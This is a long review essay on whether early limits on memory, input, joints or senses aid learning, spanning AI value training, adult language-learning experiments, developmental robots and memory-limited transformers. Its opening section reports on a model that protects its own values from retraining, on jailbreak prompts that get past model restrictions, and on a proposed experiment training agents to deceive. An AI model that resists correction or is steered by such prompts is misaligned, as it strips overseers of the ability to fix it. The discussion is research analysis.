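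Much of the reinforcement learning that makes today's models capable consists of programming and mathematics. Even perfectly accurate rewards for these tasks provide almost no information about, for example, whether the model should let people switch it off, because nothing in the tasks depends on it. The model could learn to care only about finished code. Developers who accept this version would therefore have to include choices that involve values in the long tasks. A rival explanation of the same examples is that training carries over best when it resembles the situations in which people will use the model, which would also favour realistic late training.

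In the other version, the usual order is good enough. The AI developer Anthropic has published a plan of this kind for early systems that match human experts in at least some important fields. Its researchers would start with a pretrained model, fine-tune it to be helpful, harmless and honest, and audit its values at several points in the process. They believe this could almost eliminate the risk of unknowingly giving misaligned systems of that level a chance to do severe harm, even without further breakthroughs. Late training doesn't have to succeed at the first attempt, because the developers can change it and try again if an audit finds a problem.

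The computer scientist Ernest Davis, whom *Superintelligence 20* quotes, gave a more optimistic reason. A system clever enough to manipulate people would need to understand what they consider moral, and once it did, he saw no great technical difficulty in getting it to behave accordingly. But understanding morality does not ensure moral behavior, since a confidence trickster can understand honesty without being honest. Davis's argument removes the problem of the crude stand-in but leaves the problem of motivation, which Wheaton's argument about goals has to address.

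The usual objection to late training is that it stays shallow. Minai compares it to civilizing an adult who was raised by wolves and, making the task harder, already has vast knowledge. Aydin and colleagues point out that users can get past the restrictions of even the best models with clever prompts, and that further training for an innocent purpose can accidentally undo a model's good behaviour. These failures are evidence that late training, as developers have practised it, is shallow, but they don't establish that its lateness is the cause. Value training that is brief or uses artificial situations might be just as shallow if it came at the beginning.

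The dispute has moved to the period just before developers apply large amounts of reinforcement learning. *OpenAI's myopia just keeps causing alignment problems* argues that a model should have good values before this stage. If it solves a programming task because it wants to become more useful to people, the reward strengthens that motive together with the skill. A reply to the post argues that the properties a model has before reinforcement learning do not reliably survive it, and will survive it less as developers do more of it. The reply adds that developers shouldn't want a model that protects its own values from training, because they may need to correct them. The post's author later told readers to discount the argument, having wrongly predicted that Anthropic's models were better in this respect.

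### Where the predictions differ

A developer could compare the views by giving identical models the same value lessons at different points and then the same training on long tasks. If Aydin and colleagues are right, the earliest lessons should last longest. If Wheaton is right, the lessons should work best later, after the model understands the values but before it acquires long-term goals, because lessons given too early would teach it a proxy for the values. If the training that builds abilities decides the outcome, the models should end up much alike, and moving the lessons into the long tasks should have a larger effect. *Alignment Pretraining* (2026) reports that the effects of pretraining text about AI persist through post-training, which is some evidence against the view that only the last stage matters.

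If the entanglement argument is right, deliberately training the values out of an early-taught model should damage its skills, while doing the same to a late-taught model should do little damage. If both models lose their values with equally little damage to their skills, then learning values and skills from the same sentences has not tied them together.

Ngo's plan and model raising depend on opposite assumptions about whether the effects of early training last. Aydin and colleagues need those effects to be hard for later training to remove, while Ngo needs the effects of early competition to fade. Both could be right only if good values last longer than bad ones, or if developers can find and remove the bad ones. An experiment could train agents to deceive one another in a competitive game, move them to cooperative tasks until they perform well, and then put them in a new situation where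 deception would benefit them.

Testing staged exposure requires comparing models that end up with the same abilities and knowledge. One model would have tools, long tasks and knowledge of its own training from the beginning, and another would get them only after its value lessons. If the two still make different choices once both have all three, the delay has changed the second model's values. Otherwise, it has only kept that model safer while it was learning.

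## Do people learn better when memory or input is restricted?

Newport's hypothesis predicts that adults should learn some parts of a language better when their memory or attention is limited. Psychologists have tested this by giving adults a second task, tiring them out or disrupting part of the brain with magnetic pulses. Others have changed the input instead, presenting short sentences before long ones. Most of these experiments use small made-up languages so that no participant knows the language beforehand.

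### Learning signs while doing something else

Cochran, McDonald and Parault (1999), in *Too Smart for Their Own Good*, taught adults a modified version of American Sign Language and gave some of them a second task to do at the same time. Conway and colleagues report that the adults who could give the signs their full attention learned more rigidly and were worse at using the signs in new contexts. These adults resembled the late learners in Newport's studies, who used fixed forms whose internal parts were wrong.

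However, Hudson Kam and Newport (2009) note in *Getting it right by getting it wrong* that the busy adults learned less overall, although they showed more evidence of having grasped the patterns behind the sentences. They may have broken the signs into parts, as Newport would expect. Another possibility is that they stored fewer whole signs and so had fewer fixed forms to misuse. Only the first explanation would mean that limited memory helped them learn.

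Ludden and Gupta (2000), in *Zen in the Art of Language Acquisition*, also tested the hypothesis on adults and found no benefit from limiting their capacity. Kareev and colleagues (1997) did find that people with less working memory were better at noticing a correlation between two things. This might be because a small sample often makes a real correlation look stronger than it is, but small samples also suggest correlations that don't exist.

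*Under What Conditions Can Recursion Be Learned* reviews the few studies that compared how well people of different ages pick up patterns without instruction. The older learners did at least as well as the younger ones, whereas young children should do better than older ones if a small memory helps people find patterns.

### Tired adults and hidden words

The best recent evidence for less-is-more comes from experiments on finding words in continuous speech. In Smalle, Panouilleres and colleagues (2017), *Language learning in the adult brain*, adults repeated sequences of syllables, some of which recurred. They learned the recurring sequences better after magnetic stimulation disrupted the left dorsolateral prefrontal cortex, a late-maturing area involved in deliberate control of thought.

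Smalle, Daikoku and colleagues, in *Unlocking adults’ implicit statistical learning by cognitive depletion*, then tested learning by listening alone. Adults watched a silent film while they heard 20 minutes of invented three-syllable words, spoken without pauses between them. Afterwards they heard pairs of syllable triplets and chose the more familiar triplet in each pair, so guessing would give 50%. Among 36 adults, those whose prefrontal cortex had been disrupted by stimulation scored 69%, while those stimulated elsewhere scored 57%. In another experiment, with 60 adults, those who did a tiring memory task before listening scored 65%, those who did an easier version scored 66%, and those who did neither scored 55%. In both experiments, the improvement appeared mainly in answers that people gave without confidence, which suggests that they had learned without noticing.

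The equal scores after the hard and easy tasks weaken the fatigue explanation. If fatigue helped, the hard task should have helped more than the easy one, although a small difference could go undetected in groups of 20. The remaining group did nothing beforehand, so it differed from the others in more than fatigue.

A 2026 follow-up, *The Effects of Cognitive Fatigue and Articulatory Suppression on Statistical Language Learning*, fixed this by giving students word puzzles in the comparison condition. It tested 49 students, each both when tired and when rested. It compared 24 students who did well on tests of memory span and ignoring distractions to 19 who did less well. The students also listened to some of the speech while continuously whispering "tah".

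| | Stronger memory and control | Weaker memory and control |
|---|---|---|
| Rested, listening only | 70% | 76% |
| Tired, listening only | 75% | 72% |
| Rested, whispering | 65% | 62% |

The first two rows roughly match what less-is-more predicts. The students with more capacity did worse than the others when rested but improved when tired, while the others got slightly worse. But each person answered only 18 questions per condition, so a change of five percentage points is less than one answer. Whispering had a larger effect in the weaker group, but in the opposite direction to the one the hypothesis predicts. It also restricted people while they were listening, as a child's memory does, whereas the tiring task came beforehand. The researchers attribute the harm to interference with the brain's speech-movement system. Whispering also makes it hard to rehearse sounds silently, so it probably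 restricted memory too.

Experiments outside language are inconclusive. *Ego Depletion Impairs Implicit Learning* (Thompson, Sanchez and colleagues, 2014) found that people learned a sequence of movements less well after using up their self-control on another task. *Inhibiting the right dorsolateral prefrontal cortex selectively enhances unsupervised statistical learning* (2025) tested 95 adults and found a benefit from disrupting the right side of the brain, whereas Smalle's group had disrupted the left. In adults whose brain activity wasn't disrupted, weaker memory and control are associated with slightly better learning of visual sequences, but studies of language have variously found a negative correlation, a positive one or none.

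Even if fatigue reliably improved learning, that would support only part of Newport's account. Her argument was about matching the parts of a word with the parts of its meaning, and the words in these experiments had no meaning.

### Short strings before long ones

Staged input has a somewhat better record. In 2001, Kersten and Earles played adults an invented language alongside animated events. One group heard single words, then two-word sentences and finally three-word sentences, and ended up understanding the language better than people whose input was not staged. Kersten and Earles saw this as support for the idea that limited memory helps learning, but Conway and colleagues objected that the experiment had changed only the input, not the learners' memory.

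Their own experiments used strings of letters that followed a hidden grammar. Some letters acted as nouns and others as verbs, and a singular noun had to go with a singular verb. CW and PT were correct pairs. In one version of the language, longer strings put pairs side by side, as in CWPT. In the other, they put one pair inside another, as in CPTW. Linguists call this nesting *centre-embedding*, and English does much the same in "the boy the girl loves likes the dog".

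Everyone saw the same 50 strings three times each, for four seconds at a time. One group saw strings of one pair first, then two, then three, while the other group saw them in random order. Both groups then judged whether new strings followed the rules. The wrong strings had a verb of the wrong number, so people could recognize them only if they had learned which letters went together. Another version used spoken syllables instead of letters. *Under What Conditions Can Recursion Be Learned* later repeated the nested version online with a much larger group.

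| Strings | People | Staged | Random order |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seen, side by side | 14 | 70% | 55% |
| Seen, nested | 16 | 63% | 53% |
| Heard, side by side | 16 | 60% | 58% |
| Heard, nested | 18 | 53% | 52% |
| Seen, nested, online | 100 | 56% | 51% |

Staging helped with letters but not with spoken syllables, and the benefit for nested letters was only half as large in the online group. People in that group mainly learned the pairs from staging, and most did not learn to handle nesting at all. After staged training, the group scored 65% on single pairs, 53% on strings with one pair inside another, and 50%, the same as guessing, on strings with two levels of nesting.

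The people who trained in random order learned very little. They scored 53% on the nested test, the same as eight other people who took it without any training. Training lasted only about 13 minutes, so the experiments show that staging helped people get started, but not whether the others would have caught up with more practice, as Rohde and Plaut's networks suggest they might.

Longer strings usually have more nesting, so staging could help because of either length or nesting. To separate the two, *Under What Conditions Can Recursion Be Learned* used a grammar in which some "nouns" and "verbs" had two letters, so a four-letter string could be one long pair or two short ones. Among 54 students, those who saw strings in order of nesting scored 63%, compared with 52% for those who saw them in order of length and 45% for those who saw them in random order. In a similar experiment, 43 students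 saw one syllable at a time. The corresponding scores were 65%, 61% and 54%, but the overall difference between the groups was not statistically significant.

This comparison matters for less-is-more because ordering by length is closer to a growing memory, and it helped less. A small memory limits how much a person takes in, regardless of how the input is structured. It also doesn't pick out the easy strings. Someone who can hold only two letters will get CP, PT and TW from the string CPTW, and only PT is a correct pair. A teacher who starts with single pairs shows the learner only correct ones at first.

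Lany, Gómez and Gerken (2007), in *The Role of Prior Experience in Language Acquisition*, found that people learned an invented language faster if they had already heard one with the same structure but different words. In a harder version, an extra word separated the words that belonged together, and people learned the pattern only if they had first heard it without the extra word, in examples that showed the rule plainly.

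### Children who make a language more regular

Children differ from adults most clearly when the language they hear is inconsistent. Hudson Kam and Newport taught 30 children and 16 adults a 17-word language called Sillyspeak over six short sessions. Some heard a determiner (a small word like "the") after every noun. The others heard the main determiner after a noun only 60% of the time, unpredictably, and otherwise heard either no determiner or one of several rarer ones.

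When the input was inconsistent, 19 of 22 children followed a consistent rule of their own in nearly everything they said, compared with 2 of 12 adults. The other adults mostly reproduced the inconsistency. In an earlier experiment, Hudson Kam and Newport (2005), in *Regularizing Unpredictable Variation*, taught 40 adults a larger language in which determiners appeared 45%, 60%, 75% or 100% of the time. The more often the adults had heard determiners, the more often they used them.

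Children can make a language more regular without learning it correctly. Only eight of the 19 children used the main determiner all the time. Another eight dropped determiners entirely, perhaps because they had first learned the nouns without them. By contrast, Simon, the deaf child who improved on his parents' signing, had settled on the forms his parents used most.

Whether regularizing is useful depends on what the variation means. Suppose one of two lights flashes 70% of the time at random. Adults who have to predict the next flash usually choose that light about 70% of the time, so their chance of being right is

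$$0.7 \times 0.7 + 0.3 \times 0.3 = 0.58.$$

Always choosing the most common option would be right 70% of the time, and young children are more likely to do this. Ignoring the variation works better when it is noise but loses information when it is meaningful, which may be why children do eventually learn consistent exceptions such as "went".

Memory could explain the difference between children and adults. A child who struggles to store or retrieve rare forms will tend to use common ones, and adults should do the same once there is too much to remember. Hudson Kam and Newport found some support for this when they gave adults a language with 16 rare determiners. The adults used the main determiner almost 90% of the time, although they had heard it only 60% of the time. But the children in the Sillyspeak experiment seemed to recognize rare determiners they never used, so their difficulty may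 have been in retrieving words rather than taking them in.

### The case that more is more

Brooks and Kempe's 2019 review, *More is more in language learning*, links greater capacity to better language learning and reduced capacity to childhood language disorders. This is hard to reconcile with a simple version of less-is-more, although a disorder may involve more than a small memory. Adults have also learned artificial rules when the material stayed in view, after other adults had failed to learn the same rules by ear.

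The review suggests that children may benefit from knowing less, because having fewer habits from another language lets them consider more possibilities. Newport, by contrast, argued that a small memory helps by leaving fewer possibilities to consider. Simple speech from adults seems to help at early stages, but children also benefit from richer vocabulary and grammar, so speech that always stayed simple would serve them poorly.

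Smaller pieces might even hurt learning. In *The Advantage of Starting Big*, Siegelman and Arnon (2015) found that adults learned grammatical gender in an invented language better from speech that was not already divided into words. In a language such as French, the article depends on the noun, and a learner who treats *la* and *table* as separate words from the start may pay little attention to the link between them. A learner who first stores *la table* as one piece learns the link along with the words. On this account, adults start with pieces that are too small, while on Newport's they start with pieces that are too large. Both could be true of different parts of grammar, since some require taking a form apart and others require keeping two words together.

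### Whether a busy adult is like a child

The evidence supports giving beginners examples whose structure is easy to see. It gives much weaker support to the idea that a small memory helps them, partly because the experiments imitate childhood badly. Adults given a second task have a large memory that is occupied only briefly, while a six-year-old's memory has always been small. The adults also have a full vocabulary, a first language and practised ways of studying. The second task may distract them from the lesson altogether, which a small memory need not do to a child.

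Fatigue imitates early limits in yet another way, by weakening deliberate control, and it may leave memory span largely intact. Starting small is a claim about what happens after the limit lifts, but the experiments on hidden words tested participants soon after a single session, so nobody went on to learn the language with full capacity.

A better test would teach adults a language whose words have many parts, continuing for several weeks until their scores stopped improving. One group would do a demanding second task during the first half of training, another would do it during the second half, and a third would never do it. All three would get the same sentences and then take a final test, without the second task, on combinations they had not seen before. If the first group did best, the early limit would have helped. If it beat only the second group, distraction would merely have done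 less damage early in training than later.

A fourth group would have no second task, but in the first half would hear only the fragments that members of the first group had managed to repeat back. If the fourth group did as well as the first, the benefit would come from the smaller pieces, which teachers could supply directly. If it did worse, the limit itself would have a benefit that staging the input cannot provide.

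The study would need to be larger than most of those so far. In the online experiment with letters, staging raised scores by 5 percentage points, and individual scores had a standard deviation of about 9.3 points. A standard rule gives the number of people per group for an 80% chance of detecting such a difference:

$$n \approx \frac{16}{d^2}, \qquad d = \frac{5}{9.3} \approx 0.54, \qquad n \approx 55.$$

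Children should also learn the same language, after tests of their memory and their existing knowledge of language. Newport's account predicts that, among children of the same age and knowledge, those with smaller memories will be better at breaking words into their parts. If children with larger memories do better at that as well, a small memory is probably not why children outdo adults.

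## Do robots learn better with fewer joints or weaker senses at first?

An engineer can lock a robot's joint or blur its camera, lift the limit at a chosen moment, and then have the robot learn the same task again with no limit. Nobody can do that with a child, so robots allow a more direct test of starting small than tired adults or cataract patients do. Researchers can also use robots to study a limit on the number of joints the learner has to control, which has no counterpart in language learning.

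### Too many joints

The Soviet physiologist Nikolai Bernstein wanted to know how people control bodies with so many moving parts. A body's *degrees of freedom* are the independent ways it can move. A knee has roughly one, because it mostly bends, while a shoulder has three. Having many makes a body versatile, but it also gives a beginner a huge number of possibilities to choose from, and different combinations of muscles can produce the same movement.

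Suppose a learner distinguishes ten positions for each joint. With $n$ joints that each have one degree of freedom, it has $10^n$ postures to choose from:

| Joints | Postures | Time to try them all, at ten a second |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 1 second |
| 3 | 1,000 | 100 seconds |
| 6 | 1,000,000 | 28 hours |
| 12 | 1,000,000,000,000 | about 3,200 years |

A learner that could settle one joint at a time would need only $10n$ tries, or 60 for six joints instead of a million. But this works only if the shoulder's best position stays the best once the elbow starts to move. Otherwise the learner has to search again. The table also exaggerates the problem for a learner that can tell whether each small change helped, because it never has to try most of the postures.

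Bernstein proposed that people solve the problem in three stages, which Lungarella, Metta and colleagues (2003) describe in a survey of developmental robotics. A novice first *freezes* the joints farthest from the trunk, such as the wrist and ankle, by coupling them tightly to other joints. The novice then gradually frees these joints and explores more complex movements. Eventually the learner uses gravity and the body's own momentum to make the movement more efficient.

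Infants provide some support for the idea that learners first freeze their joints, or move them together, and free them later. In their first months they kick with the hip, knee and ankle moving tightly together. Young infants also make stepping movements, which disappear by the age of four or five months and return at around twelve months, when the child learns to walk. Later work traced the disappearance to the legs gaining weight faster than the muscles gain strength, although it had looked like freezing and freeing. Studies of adults and infants have also found that the number of joints in use can rise or fall with practice, depending on the task.

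### A robot that learned to swing

In *Adaptivity through alternate freeing and freezing of degrees of freedom*, Lungarella and Berthouze (2002) studied a small humanoid robot that learned to swing like a pendulum. Its controller used neural oscillators, small circuits that produce a rhythm and adjust it to feedback from the robot's movement. In an earlier experiment on the same task, they had found that the robot explored its possible movements more efficiently when it started with fewer free joints. The restricted robot had fewer stable ways of swinging, and these guided how the other joints moved once they were freed. The restricted stage did not necessarily produce the best swinging, which was supposed to come when the other joints were released.

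Releasing joints one after another was not enough to help the robot cope better when something disturbed its swinging, though they had expected it to be. The robot had to freeze and free joints alternately. Berthouze and Lungarella developed this finding further in *Motor skill acquisition under environmental perturbations* (2004).

The swinging robot needed to refreeze its joints, so its success does not show that an immature body is useful. A person of any age can stiffen a wrist, so a mature learner can use this technique repeatedly. An infant's eyes or memory, by contrast, do not become immature again whenever the surroundings change.

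Veskos and Demiris, in *Developmental acquisition of entrainment skills in robot swinging using van der Pol oscillators*, repeated the swinging task with a simpler type of oscillator and found no benefit from releasing the knee late. Their robot hung from a horizontal bar while a camera tracked a coloured marker on its body. The oscillators received the marker's position and drove the hip, the knee or both. In two staged runs, the robot began by moving only its hip. It started using its knee after the swinging had become steady in one run and somewhat earlier in the other.

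| Joints in use | Largest swing (units) |
|---|---|
| Knee only | 61 |
| Hip only | 163 |
| Hip first, knee later | 190 |
| Both from the start, oscillators separate | 201 |
| Both from the start, oscillators linked | 206 |

The staged robot also took far longer to reach a steady swing. However, the robot was not learning in the usual sense, because the experimenters chose the oscillators' settings by hand. Veskos and Demiris point out that their oscillator has fewer settings to search through than the earlier one. Lungarella and Berthouze had claimed that staging helps with that search, so the two results are compatible. Releasing a joint late may help a robot find good settings but only slow it down once someone has found them.

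### An arm that gained joints, senses and units together

A direct comparison of learning times came in 2004 from Gómez, Lungarella and colleagues, in *Simulating development in a real robot*. An industrial robot arm held a coloured object at the edge of a camera's view and had to learn to bring it to the centre. When a movement brought the object closer to the centre, the training program rewarded the active units in the network that controlled the arm, and otherwise it punished them. The researchers scored each attempt by its directness:

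$$P = \frac{\text{shortest possible path}}{\text{path the object actually took}}$$

A perfectly straight movement scores 1, and a path twice as long as necessary scores 0.5.

One group of robots went through three stages. At each new stage, the camera image became sharper, the gripper gained one or two pressure sensors, another joint came into use and the network gained units. The network kept its old connections, and the new ones started at random. By the third stage, these robots had the same equipment as a control group that had started with full camera resolution, four pressure sensors, three joints and a network of 542 units.

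The staged robots solved the task in the first stage after an average of 483 learning cycles, in the second after a total of 1,671 and in the third after a total of 4,150. The control robots needed 7,480. Each cycle took about a third of a second, so the staged robots needed 24 minutes and the control robots 44. The staged robots spent 2,479 cycles in the final stage, a third of what the control robots needed with the same equipment, so what they learned earlier carried over.

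Fifteen experiments is a small number, but the difference between the groups is many times larger than the variation within them. The cause of that difference is harder to establish because the camera, the joints and the network all changed together. Any one of them could be responsible, and the others may have contributed nothing or even slowed the robots down. Gómez and colleagues changed them together deliberately, on the principle that a body's senses, muscles and nervous system should stay in balance as they grow. Testing that principle would require robots in which only one of the three developed. Gómez and colleagues also set out to support the idea that starting small makes a learner more robust to disturbances, but they measured only the speed of learning.

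### Blurred vision and a lenient teacher

Nagai, Asada and Hosoda (2002), in *Developmental Learning Model for Joint Attention*, separated two kinds of early help for a robot learning joint attention, which means looking at the same object as somebody else. The robot, a camera head that could turn and tilt, faced a person who held an object and looked at it. The robot had to work out where to point its cameras from the image of the person's face. It received a reward of 1 if it looked close enough to the object and 0 otherwise. The training program changed the network's connections by small random amounts after a failure and left them alone after a success.

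The early limit was blur. The width of the blur, $\sigma$, depended on the robot's current average error $E$:

$$\sigma = \sigma_{\text{start}} \times \frac{E - E_{\text{goal}}}{E_{\text{start}} - E_{\text{goal}}}$$

The blur narrowed only when the robot's error fell to a new low, so a temporary setback did not widen it again. If the error began at 0.30 and the goal was 0.10, for example, the blur would be half its original width when the error reached 0.20.

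The caregiver also helped by rewarding the robot at first for looking roughly in the right direction, then becoming stricter as it improved. This changes the task rather than the learner, because a roughly correct glance earns a reward early in training but not later.

Nagai and colleagues compared robots trained with the lenient caregiver, the blur, both or neither. The lenient caregiver made learning faster, while the blur slowed it because the robot could see less during the early and middle parts of training. On inputs the robots had not trained on, each kind of help reduced the error, and the blur did so more. The robot with both did best, succeeding in over 90% of trials with objects in new positions. *Learning for joint attention helped by functional development* (Nagai, Asada and Hosoda, 2006) again reports that the caregiver's changing standard made learning faster and the blur made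 it more accurate.

These results suggest that blur did not make Gómez's robots faster, but this is not certain because the tasks and learning methods were different. The extra joints or network units seem more likely to have caused the difference in speed.

Nagai and colleagues suggest that the blur led the robot to learn the general relation between the position of a face and the direction of a gaze before any details. This explanation fits the trained network of the robot with both kinds of help, in which some units responded to whether the caregiver was looking up or down and others to left or right. Comparing these units with those of a robot that had always seen sharply would be a better test. It is also unclear whether the blur had to come first, since no robot saw a mixture of blurred and sharp images throughout training.

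Results have varied with other robots. Nagai and colleagues describe a soccer-playing robot whose abilities grew along with the difficulty of its surroundings. It learned faster, but it ended up no better than a robot for which only the surroundings changed.

### Deciding when to lift a limit

Elman lengthened his network's memory on a fixed timetable, after a set number of passes through the sentences. A timetable is easy to use, but it doesn't depend on the learner's progress. It can lift the limit before the learner has acquired what the restricted stage was supposed to teach, or so long afterward that the learner wastes time.

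Mark Lee, Qinggang Meng and Fei Chao instead lifted a limit when learning levelled off. *Staged Competence Learning in Developmental Robotics* (2007) calls this method *Lift-Constraint, Act, Saturate*. The robot acts under its current limits until it stops discovering anything new, then the program removes a limit and the cycle repeats.

*Developmental Learning for Autonomous Robots* (Lee, Meng and Chao, 2007) tests this on a robot arm with two joints that moved over a table. The arm built a map of overlapping circular patches that linked its motor commands to its sensations of where it was, and each new patch counted as a discovery. New sensations raised a number called excitement, which determined what the arm did next, and familiar sensations gradually lost their effect. When total excitement stayed low, the program treated this as a sign that the arm had learned what it could.

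At first, the arm's fingertip sensor was off, and the arm moved about and pushed objects away without detecting them. Once discoveries levelled off, the program switched the sensor on. The arm then stopped when it touched something, and went on to touch objects repeatedly.

The same rule controlled how finely the arm divided space. Large patches cover the table quickly but treat many different positions as one, while small patches allow accurate movements but take much longer to explore. The arm started with patches 40 units across, then switched to 20 at trial 34 and 10 at trial 68. A fixed schedule that switched every 34 trials would have done the same. The rule becomes useful when another arm learns more slowly or when nobody knows in advance how long each stage will take.

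Lee and colleagues did not compare their arm with one that had every ability from the start, so their experiment shows that the rule can run a sequence of stages but not that the sequence improves learning. A plateau is also ambiguous, because progress stops both when a learner has mastered a stage and when it is stuck. Gómez and colleagues avoided this problem by requiring success before the next stage, but a robot that could not solve the task under its early limits would then never get the abilities it needed. Tying the limit to the error, as Nagai and colleagues did, has a similar weakness, since a robot whose error stopped falling would keep its blurred vision.

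Shaw and Lee (2016), in *Emergence of stages for the development of body schemas*, experimented with schedules on iCub, a child-sized humanoid robot, to match the timing of infant development. A schedule that reproduces an infant's progress is useful for studying infants, but a robot with different motors and sensors may learn best on a different schedule.

### Bodies that grow legs

Growing a physical robot is difficult, so researchers have mostly studied growth in simulation. The largest of these studies, *Morphological change in machines accelerates the evolution of robust behavior* (Bongard, 2011), used robots that started with legless, eel-like bodies and grew legs while they moved. They had to reach a light 20 metres away, either straight ahead or up to 45 degrees to the left.

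A program started with 400 random neural networks, tested each one as the controller of a robot, discarded many of the worst and made slightly altered copies of the rest. It repeated this until a robot reached the light. Each repetition is called a generation. The process is a kind of trial-and-error learning spread over many robots, although no individual robot learned during its lifetime.

In the first phase, the legs grew throughout each robot's test. When a controller succeeded, the program moved to a second phase, in which growth took only the first two thirds of the test. In the third phase growth took the first third, and in the fourth the robots had upright legs from beginning to end. Bongard compared this schedule with four others:

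- The robots always had upright legs.
- The robots always had legs, which pointed sideways in the early phases and downwards in the last, but did not change position during a test.
- The legs turned from sideways to downwards during each test, and did so sooner in each phase.
- The robots had no legs in the first phase and longer ones in each later phase, but did not grow during a test.

He ran every schedule 100 times for each of five light positions, with both a four-legged and a six-legged robot, for 5,000 runs in all. The six-legged robots that grew legs during their tests reached the final goal significantly faster than those that always had legs, wherever the light was. For the four-legged robots, the advantage was significant only in the hardest position.

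The robots whose bodies changed only between phases did worse than those that always had legs. Their controllers had adapted to one body and suddenly had to work in another, where the same motor command produced different sensations. Most of their evolved behavior stopped working and took many generations to recover. Starting small can therefore do more harm than good if the limit is lifted in large steps.

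Bongard then tested each successful controller 100 more times while small random forces disturbed the robot. The controllers that had evolved in growing bodies lost less of their performance. He suggests they were more robust because their ancestors had needed to keep moving towards the light in many different bodies.

Another of his comparisons supports this explanation, which is about variety. When the robots stayed legless throughout the first phase, so that no controller experienced the adult body until the second, evolution took longer than when the first phase included both bodies. In the successful schedules, every controller experienced the adult body by the end of its first test, and the later phases removed the infant body. The growing robots did have an easier start, because they could move for a while before they had to balance on upright legs. But the experiment gives little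 support for keeping a learner in a restricted state until it has finished learning in that state.

The early body also affected the final behaviour. Robots whose ancestors had been legless moved their spines more and their legs less, even after many generations with legs. In one typical run, some of the six legs hardly moved. Bongard thought the spine might have taken over propulsion while the legs kept the robot upright, but he had not tested this. The early limit changed which of several workable solutions evolved by preserving a habit from the restricted stage, which would be a disadvantage if the habit were a bad one.

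Benureau and Tani (2022), in *Morphological Development at the Evolutionary Timescale*, also found that growth changes how robots end up walking. Their simulated robots began with baby bodies and reached adult ones over a few thousand generations. They walked better, and in qualitatively different ways, than robots that evolved only in adult bodies. Benureau and Tani attribute this to better exploration, since the changing body kept the search from settling too soon on a mediocre solution. Step size may explain the contrast with Bongard's between-phase changes, since his robots went from legless to fully legged in three jumps.

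### Growth or variety

Naya, Faina and Duro (2021), in *Morphological Development in robotic learning*, survey research on robots whose joints, limbs or sensors change during their lifetimes. They describe the field as relatively new, and note that most developmental robotics keeps the body fixed and develops only the robot's cognitive system. According to *Engineering Morphological Development in a Robotic Bipedal Walking Problem*, development of the body has sometimes helped learning, sometimes made no difference and sometimes made learning worse. The paper cites these mixed results as a reason to work out when growth helps.

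The experiments above suggest some of these conditions. Growth seems more likely to help when the task is hard for a beginner with the complete body, as it was when Bongard's four-legged robots had to make the sharpest turn. The body also has to change gradually enough for the robot to keep its earlier skills. And what the robot learns with the restricted body has to remain useful with the complete one. Crawling with the spine still works once a robot has legs, for example, but a robot that learns to balance on locked knees may have to start again when they unlock.

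If the benefit comes from variety, the robot's body does not have to grow. *Morphological Wobbling Can Help Robots Learn* (2022) proposes varying properties such as a robot's size or motor strength from their final values during learning. Unlike growth, this doesn't have to start with a weaker or simpler body, so any benefit would have to come from the changes themselves.

Current practice in robot learning is closer to wobbling than to Bernstein's freezing. Engineers who train walking robots in simulation usually give the controller all its joints from the start. They then randomly vary the ground's friction, the body's weight and the motors' strength so that the controller will still work on a real robot, which the simulation never matches exactly. This method is called *domain randomization*. Many engineers also use curricula, starting with flat ground and adding slopes and stairs as the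 robot improves, or widening the range of random variation step by step. As in the rules described above, the robot's performance often determines when the difficulty increases.

How easily a robot can practice helps explain this preference. A simulator can run thousands of copies of a robot at once, so engineers can run the extra trials that a complete body requires. Gómez and colleagues had one physical arm that went through about three learning cycles a second, so they gained more from a shorter search. Early limits on joints are therefore most likely to help robots that have to learn in the real world, where practice is slow and a fall can break something.

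## Do memory limits help today's language models?

Today's language models learn grammar without any human-like memory limit, since a transformer can use every word in its context window exactly as written. This fits Rohde and Plaut's side of the argument but doesn't settle it, because these models train on thousands of times more text than a child hears, and a memory limit might still help when there is less text. Researchers have therefore tested memory limits on small models and child-sized collections of text. Many use data from the BabyLM challenge, a yearly competition to train the best language model on 10 million or 100 million words. Children hear roughly 10 million words in their first two to five years, and 100 million by about age 12.

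### Making a transformer forget

To predict the next word, a transformer gives each word so far a relevance score, then turns the scores into weights that add up to one. The weights determine how much each word contributes to the prediction. Engineers call this *attention*. Nothing in the standard calculation favours nearby words, so a simple way to imitate a fading memory is to subtract a penalty that grows with distance:

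$$w_d \propto e^{\,s_d - m d}$$

Here $s_d$ is the score of the word $d$ places back, $w_d$ is its weight and $m$ sets how steep the penalty is. This method, called ALiBi, was originally meant to help models handle texts longer than those they were trained on.

Suppose a model has read "The dogs that the boy feeds" and has to predict "bark". The word "dogs" is four places behind "feeds". If the two words have equal scores before the penalty, the weight of "dogs" is $e^{-4m}$ times that of "feeds". With $m = 1$ this is 0.018, so "dogs" has very little influence on the prediction compared with "feeds". With $m = 0.01$ it is 0.96, so the penalty has little effect.

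A researcher can also use a hard cutoff, so that the model attends only to the last few words. A third method is to cut the training text into short sequences, which hides everything before the start of each one. This method usually changes other things too, such as how often the training program updates the weights.

### A memory that grows during training

Mita, Yoshida and Oseki (2025), in *Developmentally-plausible Working Memory Shapes a Critical Period for Language Acquisition*, came closest to repeating Elman's experiment with a transformer. They trained a four-layer version of GPT-2, an OpenAI design from 2019, on 5 million words of speech to children aged 1 to 6. The penalty was $m = 1$ in the first of ten passes through the data and shrank to 60% of its previous value with each later pass. In the example above, the relative weight of "dogs" would be 0.018 in the first pass, 0.24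 in the third, 0.60 in the fifth and 0.96 in the tenth.

They tested the models on pairs of sentences such as "the lie on the foot is flat" and "the lies on the foot is flat". A model is right if it gives the grammatical sentence the higher probability, so guessing would score 50%. They also repeated the experiment with half a million sentences from Wikipedia. The table shows averages over three runs.

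| Memory during training | Speech to children | Wikipedia |
|---|---|---|
| No limit | 56.5% | 54.7% |
| Fixed limit | 56.8% | 54.7% |
| Grows at a steady rate | 61.6% | 58.6% |
| Grows quickly, then slowly | 62.2% | 59.1% |
| Shrinks | 56.5% | 52.9% |

This is the pattern Elman would predict. A fixed limit made almost no difference, and only the models whose memory grew did clearly better.

The averages hide large differences between kinds of sentence. A growing memory raised the score for pronoun case ("I brought the wolf my hill", not "the wolf brought I my hill") from 71% to 95%. But it lowered the score from 73% to 43% for ellipsis, where the reader has to fill in a missing word from earlier in the sentence. Mita and colleagues suggest that learning ellipsis requires a long memory from the start.

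Subject-verb agreement was central to Elman's work, but every model scored about 50% on it, so none had learned it. One possible reason is the learning rate of 0.000005, 200 times lower than in a later study of similar-sized models. Rohde and Plaut had blamed Elman's result on his training settings, and the same objection applies here, because the model without a limit may have learned too slowly. The training sequences were also at most 32 tokens long, so even that model had a fairly short memory.

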